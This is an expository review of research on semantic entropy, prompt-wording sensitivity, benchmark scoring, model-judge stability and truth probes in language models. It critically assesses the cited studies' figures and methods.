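Estimating the entropy doesn't require sorting every answer correctly. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, study a judge that compares every pair of answers and is slightly more likely to call them the same if they share a meaning than if they don't. The judge's errors are independent, and whoever computes the estimate knows both probabilities. When the two probabilities are close enough, nobody can reliably group the answers by meaning, but it may still be possible to estimate the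 entropy.

The method relies on how often randomly chosen answers agree. In the earlier example, with Paris at 0.9 and London at 0.1, two random answers share a meaning with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If there are only two meanings, that number is enough to recover 0.9 and 0.1. With up to five meanings, recovering their probabilities also requires the probabilities that three, four and five random answers all agree. Yu and Liu estimate these agreement probabilities by correcting each verdict for the known error rates, multiplying the corrected verdicts along the links that connect a group of answers, and averaging over all groups.

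The difficulty of estimating the entropy of the meanings provably depends on how many of them can be rare. With five possible meanings, the effective amount of data $N$ grows with the fifth power of the number of answers and the eighth power of the judge's gap, so if the gap halves, keeping $N$ the same requires about three times as many answers. If no meaning is rare, the squared error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. If two can be rare, it shrinks in proportion to $1/N^{1/2}$. If four can be rare, it shrinks in proportion to $1/N^{1/4}$, so halving the squared error requires 16 times as much effective data. If $N$ does not grow as the sample gets larger, no method can approach the true entropy for every possible distribution of meanings.

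Real judges confuse some meanings more often than others, and may mistake one French city for another more often than for an English one. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study this for three meanings, again with known error rates. They prove that for some judges, two distributions with different entropies give the same averages for every chain or star of comparisons among up to four answers. Only patterns that link five answers distinguish the two distributions, and the averages for those patterns are noisier. The entropy can therefore be impossible to estimate with one judge but possible with another that has the same gap and a different error pattern. In a random sample of judges that met the paper's conditions, about three quarters had such a pair of distributions.

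These theorems describe weak judges. On the trivia answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand, DeBERTa was far more accurate than the judges to which the limits apply. The limits matter more for specialised or subtle answers, where a judge may do little better than chance. The theorems also understate the difficulty, because an actual judge's error rates are usually unknown and its errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that wrongly treats an answer containing "in the body" as different in meaning from one without it will probably make the same mistake in every pair where the phrase appears.

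### Meanings that never turn up

Ten answers are often too few to include every meaning. Suppose a model's answers have five possible meanings, where the second is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. The rarest meaning then has a probability of about 0.09, so it appears less than once in ten answers on average. Discrete semantic entropy assigns zero probability to any meaning missing from the sample, so it underestimates the true entropy on average.

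Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. If many of the species in a catch turned up only once, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. If $f_1$ of the meanings in a sample of $n$ answers appear exactly once, the meanings already seen account for roughly this share of the total probability:

$$C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

For example, ten answers might express four meanings, with counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Two meanings appear once, so $C$ is 0.8, and the estimated number of meanings is 4/0.8 = 5. Treating the counts as probabilities gives an entropy of 1.09 nats. The correction first multiplies the four shares by 0.8, which leaves 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning of that size would appear in ten answers. That chance is nearly 1 for the largest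 meaning but only 0.57 for each of the smallest, so the division increases the smallest meanings' contributions more, to account for similar meanings that the sample missed. The corrected entropy is 1.42 nats.

The correction reduces the average error but can make a particular estimate worse. In a sample with nine answers of "Paris" and one of "London", the plain estimate happens to equal the true value of 0.33 nats, and the correction raises it to 0.53. Over repeated samples of ten, the plain estimate averages 0.27 and the corrected one 0.35.

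McCabe and colleagues use the larger of the Good–Turing number of meanings and the graded count from the network. This also handles cases where all ten answers differ, which make $C$ zero and break the Good–Turing formula. They tested it on five models and four question sets, using the semantic entropy of 100 answers as a stand-in for the true value. The corrected estimate from ten answers had a lower mean squared error than the plain one in all 20 combinations. On biomedical questions, the correction reduced this error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, but a mean squared error of 0.8 still means that estimates are typically off by about 0.9 nats.

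The 100-answer reference comes from the same sorting method, so the test can't show what happens when the judge is wrong. McCabe and colleagues note that false splits may raise an estimate, whereas a small sample lowers it. The two errors may partly cancel in the plain estimate, so correcting only one of them could make the estimate worse. A falsely split answer often ends up alone in its cluster, which the Good–Turing formula treats as evidence of unseen meanings. If all ten answers mean "Paris" and the judge splits one off, the true entropy is zero, the plain estimate is 0.33 and the corrected one is 0.53.

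A more accurate entropy also doesn't guarantee better detection of wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how often each had the higher AUROC in head-to-head comparisons. The corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth, ahead of the plain discrete estimate and the version that uses the model's probabilities. It ranked below two counts of meanings, kernel language entropy and, more surprisingly, the entropy over exact strings, which ignores meaning. The ranking ignores the size of each win, but it goes against the pattern of the 2023 and 2024 experiments, in which semantic entropy generally outperformed the alternatives.

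Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, found a similar mismatch. Their method, SHADE, blends a refined Good–Turing estimate with another graded count from the network of answers. With five answers per question, it reduced the average error in the number of meanings from 4.18 to 2.86 and detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.694, against 0.671 for the plain estimate. With ten answers, it still counted meanings more accurately, but the plain estimate detected wrong answers slightly better (0.705 against 0.694). These comparisons need some caution because Pan and colleagues report different scores for "plugin" entropy and discrete semantic entropy, which are the same method by their own definition.

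### Confident mistakes

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia. The answers all have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if the model always answered "Canberra". Using a larger sample or a better judge of whether answers share a meaning wouldn't reveal the error.

A model's sampled answers often agree in meaning but are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the shared answer was wrong on 44% of these questions in a Chinese question set and 25% in TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, a larger model from Baidu, the figures were 23% and 14%.

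The problem is worst with questions that invite a popular misconception. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed semantic entropy from five answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set built around such misconceptions. The mean was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Wrong answers were a little more varied, but both figures are tiny compared with the 1.61 nats that five answers with different meanings would score. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.58, while probes trained on the models' activations reached 0.77 to 0.92.

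The result is much worse than the 0.864 that Aichberger and colleagues obtained on the same question set, but they used a different model, formula and number of answers, so it's hard to say which figure is more typical. The probes also had advantages over semantic entropy, which needs no labels and uses only what the model generates. Cho and colleagues trained the probes on labelled answers from TruthfulQA itself and applied them while a model processed an answer the researchers had supplied. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone did much worse on other question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66, though training on several sets together helped the larger models. On three other, more ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was right worked about as well as reading its activations.

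A good defence of semantic entropy is that Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch arbitrary mistakes, not errors like these. A model that always answers "Sydney" isn't being arbitrary, and a score of zero correctly describes how little its answers vary. Cho and colleagues also treat uncertainty and incorrectness as different things. But this defence means that nobody should read a low score as evidence that an answer is true. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are wrong, either. One of the questions McCabe and colleagues used asks for a piece of music by Beethoven. It has several hundred right answers, so a model could give widely varying answers without ever being wrong.

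Ma and colleagues try to separate confident mistakes from confident knowledge with the raw scores that a network gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities. That conversion discards information. Scores of 20 and 10 for two tokens give the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 2, because only the difference counts. Work on image classifiers and other networks had suggested that the overall level matters too, because scores tend to be higher on inputs that resemble the training data. The proposed measure, semantic energy, averages the scores $u$ of the tokens in each answer, adds up these averages over a cluster $C$, and reverses the sign:

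$$E(C) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{s \in C} \frac{1}{T_s} \sum_{t=1}^{T_s} u(s_t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled answers and $T_s$ is the number of tokens in answer $s$. Lower energy means more confidence. When the scores are positive, a cluster with more answers has lower energy, so the measure combines agreement among answers with the level of the scores.

Semantic energy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for both models on both question sets, by 3 to 6 points on a scale of 100. On the questions with unanimous answers, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 50 by definition. Semantic energy scored between 59 and 67 on those questions, which is better than guessing but still leaves many confident mistakes undetected.

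The energy method also has a theoretical weakness, because the training objective does not fix the overall level of a model's raw scores. The objective depends only on the model's probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores behave like an energy only because of side effects of how engineers initialise and regularise the network. Energy values are therefore probably not comparable between models. The method also requires access to the raw scores, which many commercial systems do not provide.

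### Near-certain tokens, scattered answers

In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with up to a billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Their average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and question set, whether the answers were right or wrong. Mudgal concludes, in what seems like a contradiction, that small models can be certain of every token but uncertain of the answer, and that semantic entropy reveals this.

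The main example is a four-option question whose correct answer is B. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats). Mudgal's program passed the question to a larger model, which answered B.

The two numbers can't describe the same choice. Mudgal attributes the low token entropy to tokens with a probability above 0.999. If D really had that probability, the chance of getting three or more other letters in five samples would be about one in 100 million. The stated settings also include top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%, so D would be the only option left. A longer answer before the letter wouldn't explain the difference either, because if every token along the way was nearly certain, repeated samples would nearly always follow the same path.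 And since semantic entropy can't exceed the entropy over strings from the same distribution, a total near zero for the strings rules out 1.92 bits for the meanings.

The two measurements must therefore have used different sampling settings or different quantities, such as answers to differently worded prompts. Mudgal lists a single configuration for all experiments, with a temperature of 0.7, and doesn't identify any difference. The semantic entropy method used about 640 tokens per question, the total for five answers at the 128-token limit. This model's single answers used between 30 and 120 tokens, so the sampled answers were probably longer. That would fit a different prompt or stopping rule, but the token counts aren't enough to confirm it.

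Temperature alone could produce the same contradiction. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, D has a probability of 0.4 and A, B and C have 0.2 each. The entropy is 1.92 bits, and five samples might well be D, A, B, D and C. At a temperature of 0.1, the same scores give D a probability of 0.997, and the entropy falls to 0.03 bits. Someone who measured token entropy at the lower temperature and sampled at the higher one would find low token entropy but varied answers, even though the model's scores hadn't changed.

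Passing uncertain questions to a larger model improved accuracy in many of Mudgal's tests, by as much as 50 percentage points, but each test had only 20 to 50 questions. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. Llama 3.2 1B got 0% on a test with two options per question, where guessing would get about half right, so the software probably failed to read many of its answers. The same failure could distort the semantic entropy, which the software computes from the answer letters it extracts. A fair comparison between token entropy and semantic entropy would use the same prompt, temperature, top-p setting and length limit, and compute both from the same sampled answers.

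## How much do a model's answers change when only the wording of the question changes?

Rewording a question usually changes a recent model's average score by at most a few percentage points, if the scoring accepts a correct answer in any form. A larger share of individual answers changes, because the model tends to get some questions newly wrong and others newly right.

### Do models use the meaning of an instruction?

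Early models often did well even with an instruction that made no sense for the task. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested models on natural language inference, the task DeBERTa does when checking whether one answer follows from another. They wrote over 30 templates, which are prompts with blanks for the two texts. In a good template, the question is whether the first text justifies the second. In a moderately misleading one, the question is whether the second paraphrases the first, and in an extremely misleading one, it is whether the text is sports news. An irrelevant template has a cooking tip about fish flakes between the texts, and a null template adds no words.

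Webson and Pavlick tested models with 235 million to 175 billion parameters, which learned the task from 4 to 256 labelled examples. The models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with good ones, and often as fast with misleading ones. But each model did better with good templates than with at least one of the two misleading kinds, and performance was far worse with null templates than with any other kind. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered much more than the meaning of the template.

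This experiment changed the question's meaning, not just its wording. A system that followed the sports question perfectly would nearly always answer "no", and so would do badly at inference. But the result is less striking because the models also saw 32 labelled examples whose answers tracked whether one text follows from the other. A person who saw those examples may reasonably decide that the sports question is a mistake. So the experiment shows that examples can outweigh an instruction, but not that models can't tell instructions apart.

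In the trials without examples, which are more informative, most models did little better than chance, but the T0 family, which its developers had trained on hundreds of written prompts, did well. The T0 model with 3 billion parameters did about as well with misleading templates as with good ones. T0++, which was trained on more datasets, was the only model whose results differed across all the kinds of template, though it still did surprisingly well with some absurd ones.

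Larger instruction-trained models have since become much better at following odd instructions. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five Qwen3.5 models multiple-choice questions without examples and told them to pick a wrong option. They counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly under the normal instruction. On a set of school reading tests, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) still picked the right option 95.7% of the time, while the largest (27 billion) did so 4.2% of the time. The trend was similar when the models had to name the opposite of a text's sentiment. It was mostly similar when they had to double the answer to an arithmetic problem, though on one arithmetic set the largest model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

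A model can follow the meaning of an instruction and still be sensitive to its wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that instruction-trained models do worse when a valid instruction is phrased in a way they didn't see in training.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of rewording the questions themselves. They tested 23 models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero and without examples in the prompt, on three benchmarks (standard sets of questions). MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. SQuAD asks questions whose answers appear in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA asks for free-form answers about clinical cases, which a model marks out of 50 against medical guidelines.

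Llama 3.3 70B made the lexical change by replacing words with synonyms throughout each item. For the syntactic change, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, and a set of rules found transformations that the grammar allowed, such as from active to passive. Llama then rewrote the sentence, keeping its words as far as possible. The table gives the average fall in score. The SQuAD figures are based on F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The table also gives Kendall's τ, which compares the models' ranking before and after the change and equals 1 if the order stays the same.

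| Benchmark | Fall, synonyms | Fall, syntax | τ, synonyms | τ, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (percentage points) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1 points) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The model rankings in Kostić and colleagues' study look fairly stable, although they conclude that leaderboards are brittle and that models depend more on particular words than on grammar. Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, and if there are no ties, the share of pairs that swap places is (1 − τ)/2. A τ of 0.98 means about 3 swapped pairs, and 0.87 means about 16. Many of the swaps were probably between models with nearly equal scores. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after synonym substitution, but only 0.4 points on a measure of similarity in meaning had separated it from the four models that overtook it.

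The large fall in MMLU scores shows sensitivity to wording only if the synonyms preserved the meaning. The researchers relied on their instructions to Llama for this, including one to keep specialist terms, and they report no check of the results by people or a second model. In their own example, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewording changed the right answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The new options replaced the names used in psychology. A student who knew those names would find the reworded version harder, so a lower score on it isn't simply sensitivity to wording.

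The comparison between changing words and changing grammar has a related weakness. In this example, the synonym version changes the question and all four options, while the syntactic version changes only the question. The synonyms may have done more damage partly because they altered more of the text.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *Brittlebench*, where GPT-4o paraphrased the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They tested lexical, syntactic and unrestricted paraphrases and recorded the largest drop in score among the three. For Llama 3.3 70B, this drop averaged 0.9 points across the benchmarks, whereas the synonym test lowered the same model's MMLU score by 9.3 points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and GPT-5 lost 5.7, though GPT-5 had its reasoning set to the minimum. Typos and spacing errors had a larger effect, lowering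 every model's score by between 6 and 10 points. Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made some questions easier by putting them in more standard language. That could hide some sensitivity to wording, just as awkward synonyms could exaggerate it.

Larger models seem to handle rewording somewhat better, although they often lose more points on MMLU. Kostić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size (on a log scale) and its loss on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms. But a model that scores near chance has few points to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing among four options would give, and lost 0.9 points. Qwen3 4B lost 9.7 points from a score of 66.0, and its 235-billion-parameter relative lost 9.4 from 85.5. As a share of the score above 25%, those two losses are 24% and 16%. Larger models also lost less on SQuAD and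 AMEGA.

### Right answers that lose marks

Some earlier studies reported very large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites an accuracy gap of 76 percentage points between two prompt formats with the same meaning, and one of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored.

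In one example, the reference answer is "50 years" and the model answers "Fifty years". The scoring program computes F1 from the words the two answers share. Only "years" matches, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. If one prompt leads the model to write "50 years" and another leads it to write "Fifty years", the score halves even though the meaning is the same.

Multiple-choice scoring can fail in a different way. A common method ignores the model's written reply and counts as its answer whichever option the model rates most probable as the next piece of text. If the prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", the model's likely next word is "I", and the small probabilities left for the options may be a poor guide to which one it would have chosen.

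Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. GPT-4o produced the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates vary the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the required reply format, but not the question itself. The researchers scored the replies both with each benchmark's usual rigid method and with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the reference answer.

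The difference was largest for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The reported range of 17 points under the judge is impossible for 12 scores with so small a standard deviation, but 1.7 points would fit.) Older models followed the same pattern, with the standard deviation for Llama 2 7B falling from 14 points to 2, so the improvement isn't just a result of newer models being more stable.

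The models' rankings also became more consistent. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over all pairs of templates. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Model judge, same models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
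| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper's headline figures for the first three benchmarks are higher, between 0.90 and 0.95, because they include three commercial models that the rigid method couldn't score. Adding stronger models makes the models' ranking easier to reproduce even if the templates matter just as much. For the same four models, the correlation on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, reached only 0.50. A sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no rigid method for comparison, and the correlation with the judge's scoring was 0.81.

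The MATH result supports the argument about rigid scoring particularly well. That benchmark's scoring program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the model judge's. So a scorer doesn't have to be a language model to give stable rankings, as long as it accepts equivalent answers.

The SQuAD results of Kostić and colleagues are also consistent with scoring accounting for part of the measured change. Averaged over their 23 models, synonym substitution lowered exact matches by 4.2 points and F1 by 3.4, but it lowered the similarity score, which credits paraphrased answers, by only 1.8. This is weaker evidence, because the similarity score probably also gives partial credit to wrong answers. Scoring can't explain all of that study's results. Hua and colleagues reworded the text around the questions, so their experiment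 doesn't show what happens when somebody rewords a question and its options.

### Are model judges stable?

A judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may also depend on wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave two OpenAI models ten questions with two answers each and asked which answer was better. Each model judged each question 20 times under each of two prompts. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was the same under both prompts on 8 of the 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's was the same on 7.

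With only ten questions, a result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the two weren't quite equivalent. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, for which even the same prompt often produced different verdicts. This noise probably explains only a little of the disagreement, because in the main experiment the majority verdict from 20 votes matched the majority verdict from 50 votes about 97% of the time.

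Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a much larger test, with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw an item under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also saw the same instruction twice. The cost of rewording is the agreement between the two wordings minus the judge's agreement with itself:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement}_{\text{reworded}} - \text{agreement}_{\text{repeated}}$$

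Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same factual verdict 100% of the time when the instruction was identical and 95.6% of the time when it was reworded, so its Δ is −0.044. The average Δ across judges was −0.057 for factual accuracy, −0.045 for which of two responses people preferred, −0.034 for which of two passages was more relevant, and −0.181 for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. More than half of the coherence effect came from the width of the scale, since reducing the ratings to high and low shrank it to −0.074.

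The judges come from a limited number of developers, and models from the same developer may share the same weaknesses. After allowing for this, the researchers could be confident only for factual accuracy and coherence that the effect was larger than 0.02, the smallest they considered important. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. No independent reviewer has checked whether the new pairs of instructions mean the same thing, so some differences may remain.

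Bellibatlu and colleagues present their results as a response to *Flaw or Artifact?*, arguing that replacing rigid scoring with a judge may introduce the judge's own sensitivity to wording. But their judges had to decide whether a statement was true, while the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* only had to decide whether a reply matched a reference answer, which is usually easier.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of the easier task. Five judge models graded answers against a reference under five wordings of the same instructions. Their agreement across wordings averaged 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average was 0.89 when judges saw an identical prompt five times. Across wordings, individual judges ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. The judges had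 to rate completeness and accuracy from 1 to 5, so some of the disagreement is probably about whether a good answer deserves a 4 or a 5. A yes-or-no match should be more stable, but Subasic and colleagues didn't test one for this task.

The instability of judges is a smaller problem for the argument of Hua and colleagues than for comparisons of scores from studies with different judging prompts. For each benchmark, they kept the judge's prompt the same while varying the 12 templates. A quirk in that prompt could raise or lower all the scores, but it would be unlikely to make 12 different sets of replies look equally good. A judge that accepted almost anything would do that, but this is unlikely because the judge mostly agreed with people. Three students marked 3,600 of the replies, and their majority verdicts agreed with the judge's with a kappa of 0.92, though agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA,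 a set of questions about stories, at 0.67. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge also gave nearly the same results.

### Steady averages, changing answers

Some sensitivity to wording remains when people score the answers by meaning. Hua and colleagues had the students mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. This share was 88% on SimpleQA and 86% on ARC-Challenge, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond.

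The researchers take this as evidence that templates have little effect. That seems right for average accuracy, but on 27% of the questions at least one template changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. With 12 templates, one differing result is enough to count a question, so the chance that any particular rewording changes the result is much lower than 27%. The 68% figure for MATH also partly reflects the different worked examples that came with those templates.

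Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found a similar pattern when they reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that failed either a check by the same model or a two-way entailment test. They scored factual answers with a panel of model judges and treated equal numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3.

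GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% using the most common verdict across all wordings of each question. Yet the two verdicts differed on 13.9% of the questions. On the two mathematics sets, they differed on 3.1% and 4.9%.

Some of these changes did not affect whether the model was right. The panel sorted factual answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a model counted as inconsistent if it answered one wording incorrectly and declined to answer another. Qwen3 1.7B got only 1.1% of the SimpleQA questions right, but the panel's verdict changed on 21.8% of them. Nearly all of those changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted.

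Larger models were more consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of changed verdicts fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 4.1% for the largest. Letting the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering also made them more consistent, but some verdicts still changed.

Another way to express what remains is to split the variation in correctness into two parts, as Romanou and colleagues do. If $p_i$ is the share of wordings under which a model gets question $i$ right, then

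$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}_{\text{changes within a question}}$$

Variation within a question reportedly makes up as much as half of the total variance in correctness for some models. This share depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and gets the other 20 right half the time. The variance within questions is 0.05 and the total is 0.09, so the share is 56%. If the model instead always gets 50 right and 30 wrong, with the same 20 unstable questions, the total is 0.24 and the share is 21%. The reported figure covers typos and added characters as well as paraphrases. It also comes from single runs, so it includes any variation that would have occurred with the same prompt.

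Some of the remaining changes probably come from paraphrases that don't ask quite the same thing. On GSM8K, human checkers agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic filters on 92.4% of the pairs they saw. Each question had around eight paraphrases, so if the other 7.6% of pairs were all bad paraphrases, spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with GPT-5 as an additional filter. The share of changed verdicts fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for the much weaker Llama 3 8B.

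## Do a model's internal representations follow meaning or wording?

A model's activations depend on both meaning and wording. Rewording a sentence can change them more than slightly changing its meaning does, but some directions in activation space respond mainly to meaning. A probe trained on one style of wording may therefore fail on another, even if the model still has the information.

If the activations that separate true statements from false ones shift with phrasing, a probe's output may shift too. So may the model's answers and stated confidence, since the model computes them from its activations. The same problem applies to probes of semantic entropy or emotion-like states. Some dependence on wording is unavoidable, because a model has to represent exact words to quote them or to finish a sentence grammatically. The important question is whether the activations also contain something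 that stays the same when only the wording changes.

### True and false statements in unusual text

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements to look less and less like ordinary text and measured how well true statements could still be distinguished from false ones. They added one to five typos, or a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters. They also rearranged sentences into the word order of the film character Yoda and machine-translated them into French and Spanish.

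Their measure of how unusual a text is for a model is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i})\right)$$

"Charles Darwin", with token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95, has a perplexity of 1.15. A text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Haller and colleagues checked the measure on the OLMo models, whose training text is public. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in the training text (a correlation of −0.69).

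The study covered ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of statements. One set, True-False, consists of simple factual claims. For the other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), the researchers joined each question to one of its candidate answers. Two of their methods, a linear probe and a small neural network, take the activations at the statement's last token as input. The third, P(True), uses the model's output instead. The researchers show the model six worked examples, ask whether a statement is correct, and divide the probability of "correct" by the combined probability of the two options.

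With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, but got worse as perplexity rose. The same decline occurred on the other datasets. On MMLU, it was at least as steep for questions the model had answered correctly, so a correct answer on the standard test didn't mean the underlying signal was more robust.

Haller and colleagues report the rate of decline as a slope. They call their slopes standardised, but some are much steeper than −1, the limit for a fully standardised slope with one predictor. The values would fit AUROC points (on a scale of 100) per unit of perplexity. If that's right, a rise of 10 in perplexity lowers the neural network probe's AUROC by about 4 points on True-False and 18 on MMLU for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives the slopes for three sizes of Llama.

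| Model | True-False, network probe | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, network probe | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

Scale seems to have opposite effects on the two methods. The largest model has by far the steepest slope for the probe but the shallowest for P(True). But comparing probe slopes between models is risky. If the same typos lower the probe's score by 20 points on two models, but raise perplexity by 40 for one and by 10 for the other, the slopes are −0.5 and −2 even though the drop in score is the same. Larger models usually assign text a lower perplexity, so part of the 70B model's steep slope may come from a smaller rise in perplexity.

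The same problem may explain why topics with more ordinary text often declined faster, a result that surprised the researchers. High school world history has an average perplexity of 8.5 and a slope of −2.04, while electrical engineering has a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20. Noise that doubles perplexity adds 8.5 for history and 19.3 for electrical engineering, so the same drop in AUROC would give history a slope more than twice as steep. That leaves most of the tenfold difference unexplained, though electrical engineering also had less room to fall because its AUROC started at 0.64, compared with 0.83 for history.

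Not every model clearly declined. The network probe's slopes for Gemma 3 4B were within one standard error of zero on all four sets.

### A direction that failed on paraphrases

Haller and colleagues left out natural paraphrases because it is hard to generate ones that are unusual enough but keep the meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) did test paraphrases, but with a different kind of probe.

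Zolfaghari made two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one trained further on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. When Zolfaghari applied the direction learned from the original questions to reworded versions of 106 held-out questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether the rewording used synonyms, a new sentence structure, or translation into another language and back.

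Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence about how an ordinary model represents truth, because the probe separates a model trained on right answers from one trained on wrong answers, rather than true statements from false ones within a single model. The probe may also partly detect traces of the training process. When Zolfaghari trained two control versions on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell those apart too, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. The control direction and the honesty direction were nearly at right angles, so they are probably different signals, though they may overlap.

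There are also signs that something other than wording caused the fall. The original probes carried over to MMLU, a set of entirely different questions, with an AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five models. A direction tied to the phrasing of TruthfulQA questions should have failed on MMLU too. For each model, the three kinds of rewording also gave results within 0.02 of each other, although swapping in synonyms usually changes a sentence less than restructuring it.

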